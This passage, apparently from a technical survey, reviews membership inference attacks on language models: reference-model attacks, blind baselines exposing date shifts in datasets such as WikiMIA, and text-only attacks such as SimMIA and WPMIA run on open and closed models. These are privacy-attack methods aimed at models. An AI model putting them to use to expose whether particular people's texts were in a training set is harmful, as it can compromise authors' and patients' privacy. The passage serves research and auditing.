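The split is the most convincing one that outsiders have made without training a model themselves, but the attack results have limits. With 1,000 texts on each side, an AUC must reach about 0.525 to be distinguishable from chance, so the test could have missed a small effect. The six attacks don't include the reference-model attack, which performed best in Duan and colleagues' tests. Most of the members were also used in training long before the checkpoint, and models partly forget early training data. Duan and colleagues observed that attacks work better on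 texts used recently in training, so drawing members from the last few hundred steps might have produced higher scores on the same checkpoint.

### Attacks with many reference models

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Jamie Hayes and colleagues asked whether such poor results come from weak attacks or from models that leak little. They ran LiRA, which approximates the likelihood ratio by training reference models, at a much larger scale than anyone had tried on language models. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture on C4, a public collection of web text.

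Each attack used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of a fixed pool of texts, so any given text was in the training data of about 64 models and absent from the rest. Suppose a text's loss is usually around 2.9 in models that trained on it and around 3.0 in models that didn't. If the target model's loss on the text is 2.88, the text was probably in the target's training data. The attack compares the target's loss on a text only with the reference models' losses on the same text, so it doesn't matter whether the text is a cliché or a page of random numbers.

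In their main experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained each model for one pass over the data, using 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for making the best use of a fixed computing budget.

| Parameters | 10M | 85M | 302M | 489M | 604M | 1,018M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

These scores are well above the near-chance results of the standard attacks, so models of this kind retain traces of individual texts after one pass. But the AUC never reached 0.7, and it didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. More reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling their number from 256 to 512 raised the AUC by only 0.2% on a model with 140 million parameters.

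Changes to the training made a bigger difference. The attack AUC was 0.620 for a model with 44 million parameters after one pass over its full training set. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model of the same design for two passes over half the data, using the same total number of tokens, the AUC was 0.744. For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

The starting AUC of 0.573 is well below the 0.678 that the same design scored after one pass in another experiment. Hayes and colleagues attribute the gap to chance variation between runs and to quite different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the parameters. So two models of the same size, after one pass over the same amount of data, can differ by 0.1 in AUC because of settings that closed developers don't disclose. A gap of that size between Claude and Llama would be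 weak evidence of a difference between closed and open models in general.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the attack's decisions about single texts were stable. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the order, and attacked each copy with the same reference models. The AUC barely changed, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007, but the decisions on individual members varied much more. With the threshold set at an FPR of 2%, about 18% of members got verdicts that were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning that the attack flagged them in roughly 52 to 75 of the 127 copies. For an author with one book or a doctor with one paragraph, a correct verdict could depend heavily on the order in which the developer shuffled the data.

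A high membership score also doesn't mean that the model will reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily their attack identified a text as training data and how easily standard methods could extract it.

### The cost of a good reference model

Nobody outside the developer can run this attack properly on a frontier model. An attacker would have to train 128 models of similar size and design on data drawn from the same sources, and the developers of Llama, Qwen and Claude don't disclose those sources in full.

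Training reference models for released language models would be too expensive even if the developers published everything. The largest model in the experiments by Hayes and colleagues trained on about 20 billion tokens. OLMo 2 1B has about as many parameters but trained on 4 trillion tokens before its final stage, roughly 200 times as many. Banaei and colleagues could not afford to repeat that training even once. Tao and Shokri note that most attacks designed for language models avoid using reference models because of this expense.

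Banaei and colleagues measured how much a single reference model can add to an attack on OLMo 2 1B's final stage. They varied only the reference, keeping the same target model and the same 4,832 pairs of documents, each inserted once or held out.

| Reference model | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 |
| The released checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.603 |
| A run of the final stage with the same data in another order | 0.745 |
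| A run with the same data and order, except for the insertions | 0.767 |

The model had retained the same information in every row, but the AUC ranged from near chance to well above anything Duan and colleagues found on ordinary text. This makes comparisons between models uneven. Someone attacking OLMo can download an earlier checkpoint or a sister run, whereas Meta doesn't release intermediate checkpoints of Llama and Anthropic doesn't release any version of Claude's weights.

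A test that uses a reference model can wrongly identify a document as a member because the target model trained on similar text. The model with the insertions also got better at predicting arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues had not inserted, because it had trained on other arXiv papers. The average gain in log-probability per token was 0.042 for those papers, larger than the 0.023 gain from inserting a paper itself. When they compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had never seen with non-members from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time. If Claude trained on more medical writing than the reference model did, the doctor's paragraph could look like a member for the same reason.

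Combining documents makes detection much easier when the non-members are properly matched. Attacks using even the best reference identified few individual members at a low false-positive rate, but with that reference Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents as a group. They needed 87 pairs when they used the earlier checkpoint as the reference.

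### Larger and post-trained models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and most tested models that had only been trained to predict text. Commercial models are generally larger, and their developers then train them to follow instructions and hold conversations, a stage called post-training.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on post-trained versions of OLMo 2 with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, using nine kinds of training data. Within each kind, it matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by quality and date. A bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.52, which is about chance. The best attack that needed no labeled examples was the old zlib score, with an average AUC of 0.68. Its AUC rose from 0.63 on the smallest model to 0.72 on the largest, but the average for all such attacks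 barely rose beyond 13 billion parameters.

Much of the attacks' success came from specially prepared mathematics problems. The more effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.86 on those problems and 0.59 on everything else. Mathematical text from the web was no easier to detect than other web text. A tester could therefore raise or lower a model's average considerably by choosing different sources.

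The scores are also higher than those on CheckMIABench, and part of the gap may come from how Shi and colleagues chose the non-members. They kept only candidates in which fewer than 20% of the 13-word sequences appeared in the training data, but applied no equivalent filter to members. Duan and colleagues raised AUCs considerably with a similar one-sided filter. A bag-of-words check ignores word order, so it could miss differences between members and non-members in longer phrases.

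Even the ranking of attacks depends on how the test is built. Min-K% scored 0.66 and Min-K%++ scored 0.56 in Shi and colleagues' test, but they scored 0.527 and 0.559 in Banaei and colleagues' test, which matched documents by how hard they were for the model to predict. The attack that wins on one open-data benchmark may therefore not be the best one to use on Llama.

None of these results can be reliably extrapolated to frontier models. Duan and colleagues found larger models somewhat easier to attack. Hayes and colleagues found the same when every model trained on the same amount of data, but the pattern disappeared when larger models got more data, as they do in practice. Repetition may matter more than size. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the share of arXiv papers identified at an FPR of 1% rose from 6% for papers inserted once to 41% for four copies and 79% for eight. These figures are rough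 because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition.

Most of the evidence survived post-training when Banaei and colleagues put their model and its reference model through the full official recipe. The average effect on log-probabilities kept 89% of its size, and the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The change varied by source, with the AUC falling from 0.962 to 0.745 on Stack Exchange posts but rising from 0.718 to 0.737 on arXiv papers. Two models that leaked equally before post-training could therefore score differently afterwards, depending on the texts in the test. The attack also used a reference model that had gone through identical post-training, with the same data in the same order, which outsiders won't have for Claude or GPT.

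## Datasets assembled after training, and classifiers that never query the model

Researchers can't look up which texts Claude, GPT and Llama were trained on, as they can for Pythia and OLMo. They instead assemble a test set after training and presume, usually from dates, which of its texts were in the training data. Developers train on large copies of the public web, so a Wikipedia article from 2015 was very probably in the training data of any large model released since. An article written after the training cutoff, the date when the developer stopped collecting data, can't have been in the training data.

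Labels of this kind may well be right, but every member is older than every non-member. Suppose the researcher with the doctor's paragraph builds such a set from published case reports, with those from before 2017 as members and those from the past month as non-members. The recent reports mention drugs and guidelines that didn't exist when Meta and Anthropic collected their data, so both models predict their text less accurately. Her attack would therefore score the old reports higher even if neither model had trained on any of them.

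WikiMIA, a dataset from 2023, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events from 2023 onwards, so it suits any model trained in between. BookMIA, a similar dataset of books, takes its members from well-known titles that GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 appeared to have memorized and its non-members from books first published in 2023 or later. Many researchers then used these datasets or built their own in the same way. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, counted at least ten new attacks whose developers had tested them on such datasets.

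### Guessing membership without a model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to guess membership in eight such datasets without querying any model. They used three simple methods:

- **Dates.** A script finds every date in the text and predicts "member" if the latest one falls before a threshold.
- **Bag of words.** A classifier learns from labeled examples which words are more common in members. It trains on 80% of the texts and predicts the other 20%.
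- **Rare words.** A program ranks short sequences of words or characters by how much more often they occur in members than in non-members. It picks the best, repeats the search, and then flags any new text that contains one of its picks. This suits low FPRs, because a few telltale phrases can identify some members with hardly any false alarms.

The table sets the best blind result on each dataset beside the best published attack, which did query a model.

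| Dataset | Members / non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia events before 2017 / from 2023 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Well-known books / books from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | Articles before March 2020 / after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers before July 2020 / from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
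| arXiv, all months | Papers before March 2023 / from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, adjacent months | Papers from February 2023 / March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Gutenberg | Old books put online before / after February 2019 | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions / captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

On WikiMIA, the date rule caught 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, more than the best attack did. The bag-of-words classifier caught 94.7% at the same rate. For the arXiv papers from all months, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This caught 10.6% of members with no false positives.

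Some of the clues are unrelated to a text's subject. Both groups in the Gutenberg dataset were limited to books first published between 1850 and 1910 so that the language would match. But Project Gutenberg, the free online library that hosts the books, had meanwhile changed the standard text it adds at the front, including a link whose ending changed from ".htm" to ".html". Even without the added text, the blind method identified 16.6% of members at an FPR of 1%. In LAION-MI, a dataset for testing image models, the few captions with Cyrillic letters were mostly members because the translation program that produced the non-member captions rarely output such letters.

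Some of these comparisons are weaker than others. The blind baseline and the best attack score almost the same on both temporal datasets and on the adjacent months of arXiv. Das and colleagues also had to rebuild the unpublished arXiv and Gutenberg datasets, so the two scores for those datasets come from slightly different texts. And their classifiers learned from labeled examples, which most attacks don't have. None of this makes the attacks' scores evidence of leakage, because the texts alone are enough to score at least as high.

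Duan and colleagues found signs that existing attacks respond to the age of the texts, although an attack could in principle ignore it and still score well. When they tested attacks on Pythia using arXiv papers, the scores rose as they took the non-members from later months, even though the model and the members' source stayed the same.

Meeus and colleagues released their study in the same week as Das and colleagues and reached the same result with a different classifier, a set of 500 small decision trees that use counts of common words. On six datasets assembled after training, its AUC was 0.99 for WikiMIA, at least 0.97 for the full Gutenberg books, 0.94 for BookMIA, 0.69 for full arXiv papers, 0.61 for questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and 0.60 for arXiv abstracts. They also listed the words that revealed membership, which for WikiMIA were mostly years. For BookMIA they included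 fragments such as "didn" and "hadn", because the two groups of books differed in how they wrote contractions. When they cut the first and last tenth of each Gutenberg book to remove the added text, the AUC fell only to 0.89, partly because the books added later contained less outdated spelling and fewer racial slurs.

The arXiv abstracts are the mildest case because abstracts seldom contain dates. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.60 on them by detecting changes in subject, such as the growing use of "training" and "github". Removing the years from a dataset therefore removes the most obvious clue but not the shift in subject.

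### Four remedies and the conditions they need

One of the four alternatives Meeus and colleagues recommend is to use a random split that the developer made before training, as Pythia's developer did. On texts drawn directly from the Pile's training and test sets, their classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. This works only if the developer held texts back at random and published both groups, which rules out Claude, GPT and Llama.

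The developer, or an author who publishes on the web, can also plant canaries before training starts, although these may be easier or harder to detect than ordinary text.

Researchers can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a small dataset, and choose that dataset's members at random. Anyone who can download a model can afford this. But the result applies to the fine-tuning texts, which the model was trained on recently and perhaps repeatedly. It doesn't show how much Llama retains of a paragraph that Meta used once among trillions of tokens.

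When a model is already trained and its training data is secret, testers can only assemble a dataset afterwards and control for the differences between members and non-members. The best-developed way to do this borrows regression discontinuity from economics, where researchers compare households just above and just below the income limit for a welfare program. The tester takes members from just before the training cutoff and non-members from just after it. Meeus and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, an open-weight model with known training data, using arXiv papers from February and March 2023. The AUC of their classifier, which never queries the model, fell from 0.69 to 0.534, and the attacks scored close to guessing.

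This design needs an accurate cutoff date and a source that publishes a lot around that date. ArXiv adds more than 10,000 papers a month, but too few crime novels are published for the design to work with them. Even texts written a month apart can differ in ways that reveal their date. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a tag from the template of a conference whose deadline fell in early March.

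The tester can also search a larger pool for members and non-members with similar vocabulary, or for a subset that a blind classifier can't separate. Either approach removes only the differences the tester thought to measure. The captions in LAION-MI were selected this way so that the two groups would match on average, but the blind method still found members among the unusual captions.

### One attack, two datasets and opposite rankings

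A shift in dates can distort a comparison between models even when the researcher runs the same attack on Claude and Llama with the same texts. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows through experiments that the shift affects both results but doesn't cancel out.

Their n-gram coverage attack needs only generated text. It gives the model the first half of a text, asks for a continuation as close to word for word as possible, and collects 50 continuations no longer than the missing half. It then measures how much of the true second half each continuation covers:

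coverage = (words of the true second half inside a matching run of at least L words) / (all words of the true second half)

Suppose the second half of the doctor's paragraph has 40 words, and one continuation contains a run of ten and a separate run of six. With L = 5, the coverage is 16/40, or 0.4. A shared run of three words would add nothing. The attack uses the highest coverage among the 50 continuations as the text's score, because a model seldom reproduces long stretches of a text it hasn't seen.

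Hallinan and colleagues ran the attack on two Wikipedia datasets. WikiMIA-24, which other researchers had built, keeps WikiMIA's members from before 2017 but takes its non-members from after March 1, 2024. Hallinan and colleagues built the second, the Hard set, from Wikipedia articles that existed at the end of 2016 and were edited in 2024 or later. They took the 2016 version of each article's summary as a presumed member and the latest version as a non-member. They kept a pair only if the wording differed substantially and the lengths differed by no more than 20%. Of about 27,000 articles, 1,040 passed, and they used 1,000. Because each pair covers one subject, an attack can't succeed by telling old topics from new ones.

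The table gives the AUC of the coverage score for six of the models. The last row is a blind baseline from *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025). It is a simple classifier trained on features of the texts alone.

| | WikiMIA-24 | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct (closed) | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 version (closed) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | 0.84 | 0.57 |
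| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-7B (open-weight) | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-65B (open-weight) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Blind baseline (no model) | 0.999 | 0.577 |

On WikiMIA-24, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o look much easier to attack than the older GPT-3.5 models, but on the Hard set they look harder to attack. The comparison between closed and open models also reverses. GPT-4 Turbo appears to leak far more than LLaMA-65B on WikiMIA-24 but less on the Hard set.

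Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer models such as GPT-4o are more robust to membership inference, and they suggest a trend towards better privacy protection. Only the results on the Hard set support this, and chance alone doesn't explain the pattern there. With 1,000 texts in each class, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.013, so the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo could be noise, but the 0.09 gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Instruct is too large to be noise.

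The Hard set can fairly be defended as the better dataset, and the blind baselines support that. But attacks on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o score no higher on it than a classifier that never queries a model, so their results are weak evidence of any leakage. A low score from one text-only attack also gives only a lower bound on leakage, so it can't establish that a model is robust.

The labels on the Hard set may also be less accurate for newer models. OpenAI's stated cutoff is August 2021 for the GPT-3.5 models and late 2023 for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Suppose Wikipedia's editors rewrote an article in 2019 and changed one sentence in 2024. The 2024 version counts as a non-member, but nearly all of its text was probably in the training data of a model with a 2023 cutoff. If OpenAI used a recent copy of Wikipedia, that data may not include the 2016 version, which counts as a member. Both errors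 lower the AUC, and both are more likely the closer the cutoff is to 2024. The AUC could therefore be lower for newer models even if their training data is no better protected.

WikiMIA-24 could produce the opposite ranking for an equally irrelevant reason. A more capable model is more likely to continue an article about a pre-2017 event with the right names and results, even if it learned them from other documents. No model with a 2023 training cutoff can do that for an event in mid-2024. The gap between old and new articles would then grow with the model's general knowledge. This fits the high scores of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, although the experiment doesn't separate general knowledge from memorization of the articles.

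The other datasets don't settle the question. On BookMIA, Hallinan and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 models, and the coverage score's AUC of 0.84 to 0.91 was no higher than the blind baseline of 0.914. On Pythia, with a random split from the Pile, the same attack's AUC was only 0.53 or 0.54. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that WikiMIA and WikiMIA-24 probably contain a date shift, and say they used them because there are few alternatives for testing closed models.

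### WikiMIA-25 and the retirement of old models

Datasets based on dates also become less reliable as newer models replace older ones. Anyone who has downloaded LLaMA can keep testing it on WikiMIA, but a developer can withdraw a closed model at any time, and its replacement has usually trained on newer data. The oldest version of Google's Gemini that Yi and Li could still access was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has a training cutoff of June 2024. WikiMIA-24 takes its non-members from March 2024 onwards, so the model may have trained on some of them.

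Yi and Li built WikiMIA-25 from events added to Wikipedia. Its members were added between January 2015 and December 2016, and its non-members between March and September 2025. They cut the texts to 32, 64 or 128 words, which gave 759, 875 and 529 pairs. The commercial models that they, and later Niu and colleagues, attacked had training cutoffs early enough for these labels to make sense. A model trained on data from after September 2025 will need another version.

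Each update makes the shift between members and non-members worse. The members still date from before 2017, while the non-members are taken from later years so that they postdate the training of newer models. The two groups are at least six years apart in WikiMIA, seven in WikiMIA-24 and eight in WikiMIA-25. Blind classifiers already separated the first two datasets almost perfectly, and nothing in the construction of WikiMIA-25 would make it harder for them.

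The ReCaLL attack scored an AUC of 0.961 on WikiMIA-25 when Yi and Li ran it on Pythia-6.9B. It scored about 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B in a test by Wang and colleagues, which split the training data at a checkpoint. The difference in model size is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since Duan and colleagues found that attacks improve only slightly from the smallest Pythia model to the largest.

Other attacks can be compared on models of the same size. With Pythia-6.9B, the plain loss scored 0.730 on WikiMIA-25 and Min-K% scored 0.773. Meeus and colleagues ran both attacks on the version of Pythia-6.9B trained on deduplicated data, using Wikipedia texts from the Pile's own random split, and each attack scored 0.515. Their classifier, which never queries the language model, scored 0.516 on the same texts.

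ReCaLL may be more affected by the shift than the other attacks because it places known non-members before each text. *ReCaLL* (2024), the paper that introduced the attack, tested it on WikiMIA, where the known non-members are recent texts by construction. On WikiMIA-25, they come from 2025. Placing several articles about 2025 before another one probably helps the model predict its year and style, but would not help with an article about 2015. That would separate the groups by age even if the model had trained on neither. Yi and Li's own attack uses the same technique, and they found that it works better when the added non-members resemble the text being tested.

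### Training and reporting a blind baseline

Any attack result on a dataset assembled after training should be reported with a blind baseline, the score of a classifier that never queries the model. A poorly built baseline can make a bad dataset look sound. The classifier should get exactly the same text as the attack. If the attack uses the first 32 words of each article, the classifier should too, because the rest may contain more dates or fewer. The classifier also needs enough training examples. With a set of only 240 texts, a classifier trained on most of them might score near chance (0.5) only because it had too little data. For WikiMIA-25, a tester could train the classifier on the several hundred pairs that Yi and Li left out of their paid tests, then score the same texts as the attack.

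The tester must never score a text that the classifier trained on, since a flexible classifier can learn which of those texts are members. Cross-validation avoids this without wasting many texts. The tester divides the texts into parts, for example ten, trains on some of them, scores the others, and rotates until every text has a score. Das and colleagues used ten rounds, and Emelyanov and colleagues used five.

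Related texts should stay on the same side of the classifier's train/test split. In BookMIA, one author's books could fall on both sides, and a classifier might recognize a character's name. When Das and colleagues kept each author's books together, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, still far above chance. In the Hard set, both versions of an article should stay together. A classifier trained on the 2016 version of an article about a bridge might associate "bridge" with membership and misclassify the 2024 version, which would make the baseline too low.

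Testers should try several types of classifier because the features that separate members from non-members vary by dataset, such as years in WikiMIA and a file extension in Gutenberg. They should report the strongest classifier's result with its margin of error, using the same measures as for the attack, because two groups can look alike on average and still differ at a low false positive rate, as in LAION-MI. A baseline near 0.5 is some evidence that the groups match, but a better classifier might still separate them.

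When the baseline scores well above 0.5, subtracting its score from the attack's does not isolate leakage, because differences between members and non-members can raise one attack's score and lower another's. Shi and colleagues showed this using their matched test sets for OLMo 2. They kept the non-members but replaced the members with a random sample from the training data, which reintroduced differences in quality, date and vocabulary. On mathematical web pages, this raised the AUC of the plain loss by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib score by 0.31. The largest change for each attack they compared ranged from 0.09 to 0.42, with no consistent direction.

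Suppose two attacks would each score an AUC of 0.55 on matched texts, but the shift moves one to 0.84 and the other to 0.24. A blind baseline on the shifted texts scores 0.80, which is 0.30 above guessing. Subtracting 0.30 gives 0.54 for the first attack, which is close to the true 0.55 by luck, and −0.06 for the second, which is impossible for an AUC. No single correction could be right for both, because the shift raises one score and lowers the other. The same problem arises when one attack is run on two models and one of them predicts text about old events better than the other.

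Subtracting the blind classifier's AUC from the attack's also fails when the blind classifier is nearly perfect. If its AUC is 0.99, an attack that used real traces in the model to identify every member would score only 0.01 higher, and the tester might conclude that the model leaks almost nothing.

A proper correction, such as the one by Even and colleagues, compares members with non-members that have similar features. A blind classifier that is almost always right is a sign that there are too few such non-members. In WikiMIA, hardly any article from 2023 is similar enough to one from before 2017 for this comparison, so the tester needs different texts instead of a better correction method.

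## The same model attacked with different levels of access

The researcher with the doctor's paragraph attacked Llama using its exact probabilities and Claude using only its generated text. To find out how much the missing probabilities matter, she can attack Llama twice on the same paragraphs, once with its probabilities and once with only its text. The model, its training data and the labels are the same in both tests, so any difference in the results must come from what she could see and how each attack used it.

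Those two causes are hard to separate, because an attacker who sees less usually has to run a different attack.

### How the text-only attacks work

SaMIA, from *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), prompts the model with the first part of a text and samples several continuations. It then scores the text by how many word sequences from the true ending appear, on average, in each continuation.

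Attacks that generate long continuations lose much of the evidence. If the doctor wrote that she treated the patient with colchicine and the model writes "antibiotics", the rest of the continuation will be about antibiotics, even if the model would have predicted the doctor's next sentence well. Newer attacks therefore generate one word at a time and replace it with the true word before generating the next. When Yi and Li removed this step from their own attack, SimMIA, its AUC on Pythia-6.9B fell from 0.701 to 0.558 on 32-word WikiMIA texts and from 0.732 to 0.477 on 128-word texts.

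*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced PETAL, which measures how similar in meaning each generated token is to the true token. It then converts that similarity into an estimated probability, using a formula fitted on an open-weight model. Using a formula from another model seems reasonable, since its slope was between 3.47 and 3.83 on four quite different open-weight models. PETAL works token by token, so the attacker has to know how the target model splits text.

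SimMIA and WPMIA, the attack by Niu and colleagues, need only the text that a model generates. Suppose the doctor's paragraph contains "we treated the patient with colchicine". Both attacks send the model everything up to "with" and ask many times for the next word. They then do the same with several known non-members placed before the paragraph. WPMIA does this a third time, with known members in that position.

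Both attacks also give partial credit for words close in meaning to the true one. An embedding model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is 1 for identical words and lower for less related ones. Say that "prednisone" has a similarity of 0.6 to "colchicine" and "antibiotics" has 0.2. With ten samples in each condition, the invented results might be:

| Texts placed in front | colchicine | prednisone | antibiotics | SimMIA's word score | WPMIA's estimated probability | Its logarithm |
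|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.250 | −1.39 |
| Known non-members | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.152 | −1.89 |
| Known members | 3 | 3 | 4 | (not used) | 0.348 | −1.06 |

SimMIA rescales each similarity c to (c + 1)/2, so the three words score 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Without added texts, the average over the ten samples is (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6)/10, or 0.74. With non-members in front, it is 0.70, which gives a ratio of 0.70/0.74, or about 0.95. SimMIA computes this ratio for every word, averages the ratios and reverses the sign. A text would score −1 if the added non-members made no difference. If they lower its word scores, the text gets a higher result, such as −0.95, and looks more like a member.

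Yi and Li also tested an exact-match version, SimMIA*, which gives no credit for similar words. In this example, it would estimate the probability of "colchicine" as 0.2 without the non-members and 0.1 with them, for a ratio of 0.5. This ratio is a much stronger signal than 0.95, but it depends on a single sample.

WPMIA gives each sampled word a weight of exp((c − 1)/τ), where τ controls how quickly credit falls as the meaning gets further away. With τ at 0.2, the three words are worth 1, 0.135 and 0.018, so "antibiotics" counts for almost nothing. The average weight is the estimated probability. WPMIA takes its logarithm and averages the logarithms over all the words in the text, separately for each condition. The membership score is

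(average with non-members − average with members) / (average with neither)

If "colchicine" were the only word, the score would be (−1.89 + 1.06)/(−1.39), or 0.60. If the added texts made no difference, it would be 0. Averaging comes before dividing because a word the model is nearly certain of has a logarithm close to zero, and dividing by it gives a huge number. When Niu and colleagues divided word by word and then averaged, the AUC dropped to between 0.49 and 0.51.

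With 100 samples per word, SimMIA takes about 6,400 requests to test a 32-word text, and WPMIA takes about 9,600. Someone with the weights can get the loss of the whole text by running the model once.

### Gaps on open-weight models

Yi and Li report that their text-only attack trails the best log-probability attack by only 0.061 AUC on WikiMIA and 0.034 on MIMIR. But the WikiMIA figure is for SimMIA* and the MIMIR figure is for SimMIA. The table gives averages over the models, text lengths and sources in each benchmark. WPMIA's results are from Niu and colleagues.

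| | WikiMIA | MIMIR |
|---|---|---|
| Best log-probability attack | 0.851 (ReCaLL) | 0.736 (loss) |
| SimMIA | 0.723 | 0.702 |
| SimMIA* | 0.790 | 0.629 |
| WPMIA | 0.837 | 0.726 |

An attacker who had to choose one version in advance would trail by 0.128 and 0.034 with SimMIA, or by 0.061 and about 0.107 with SimMIA*. On a closed model, where nobody can check the labels, the attacker can't reliably tell which version works better.

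WPMIA nearly closes the gap on both benchmarks, but it uses both known members and known non-members, while ReCaLL uses only known non-members. Niu and colleagues took that idea from Con-ReCall, which does the same with exact log-probabilities, but they did not include Con-ReCall in the comparison. The best attack with full access may therefore be further ahead than the table shows.

The choice of log-probability attack to compare against matters just as much for PETAL. He and colleagues describe PETAL as on par with attacks that use probabilities, and on Pythia-6.9B with 32-word WikiMIA texts, it and the plain loss both had an AUC of 0.64. They did not include ReCaLL, which scored 0.861 in Yi and Li's test with the same model and text length. The drop in AUC from working without probabilities is therefore zero when PETAL is compared with the plain loss, but more than 0.2 when it is compared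 with ReCaLL.

A better way to isolate access is to compute the same score from exact and from estimated probabilities. Niu and colleagues tested simpler versions of WPMIA that make this possible. With no added texts, WPMIA estimates the average log-probability, which the loss attack measures exactly. With only non-members added, it estimates the ratio that ReCaLL measures exactly. These are the AUCs for Pythia-6.9B on WikiMIA, with 100 samples per word for the estimates:

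| Score | 32 words | 64 words | 128 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, exact (loss) | 0.635 | 0.600 | 0.652 |
| Average log-probability, estimated | 0.588 | 0.554 | 0.620 |
| Ratio with non-members in front, exact (ReCaLL) | 0.861 | 0.898 | 0.874 |
| Ratio with non-members in front, estimated | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.762 |

Without exact probabilities, the plain score performs worse by 0.03 to 0.05 and the ratio by 0.10 to 0.13. The comparison is inexact because the estimates give credit for similar words and the two ratios may use different non-members. Even so, the table suggests that the loss in performance from text-only access depends on the score. The estimated ratio also beats the exact loss at every length, which shows that adding non-members helps more than having exact probabilities.

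The gap can be much wider when the attacker can tolerate few false alarms. On the WikiMIA-25 texts, ReCaLL's AUC against the open-weight model Qwen3-8B was 0.910 and SimMIA's was 0.749. At an FPR of 5%, ReCaLL identified 43.4% of the members and SimMIA identified 4.4%, slightly fewer than guessing would. SimMIA's AUC on Qwen3 is uncertain, because Niu and colleagues got 0.630 when they reran the attack with the same number of samples per word. The small test set and a different choice of added texts could each explain part of the difference between the two SimMIA results. ReCaLL's AUC is 0.16 higher than the first result and 0.28 higher than the second.

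Hallinan and colleagues compared access levels on fine-tuning data. They used TÜLU, a family of open-weight models made by training Meta's LLaMA models further on a published mixture of instructions and answers. Their n-gram attack gave each model the user's first message and measured how much of the true answer its replies covered. On TÜLU-65B, this attack had an AUC of 0.85 or 0.86, depending on how they scored the overlap, while the loss attack reached 0.92. On TÜLU-7B, the n-gram attack reached 0.79 and the loss attack 0.84.

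These scores are far above those for pretraining data, which fits other evidence that models retain more of the data they were trained on recently and repeatedly. But the non-members came from instruction datasets that TÜLU's developers had considered and rejected. Each dataset has its own style and subjects, so a classifier that never queries TÜLU might also separate members from non-members. The comparison still shows that a text-only attack can come fairly close to the loss attack's score on these texts, whether the scores reflect membership or differences between the datasets.

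### A closed model that returns some log-probabilities

Yi and Li ran the same kind of comparison on a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, whose API returned both the tokenization and the log-probabilities of generated tokens. They used the WikiMIA-25 texts and gave SimMIA more information in steps.

| What SimMIA could use | AUC on GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|
| Generated text only | 0.853 |
| Text and tokenization | 0.870 |
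| Text, tokenization and log-probabilities | 0.937 |

With access to the tokenization, SimMIA sampled token by token instead of word by word. With access to the log-probabilities, it weighted each distinct sampled token by the probability the model had given it, whereas the text-only version has to rely on how often the token came up. The rest of the attack stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of access better than one between SimMIA and ReCaLL.

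With about 120 texts of each kind, the standard error is roughly 0.025 for the lowest of these AUCs and 0.017 for the highest. The gain of 0.017 from tokenization could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-Chat, which returned tokenization but no log-probabilities, gained only 0.011. The further gain of 0.067 from log-probabilities is less likely to be due to chance, especially because the texts were the same each time.

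A text-only attacker with more money might get some of that gain by taking more samples. Yi and Li took only ten samples per word on this dataset. Taking a hundred would have brought the text-only estimates closer to the true probabilities, at ten times the cost.

### How a date shift changes the gap

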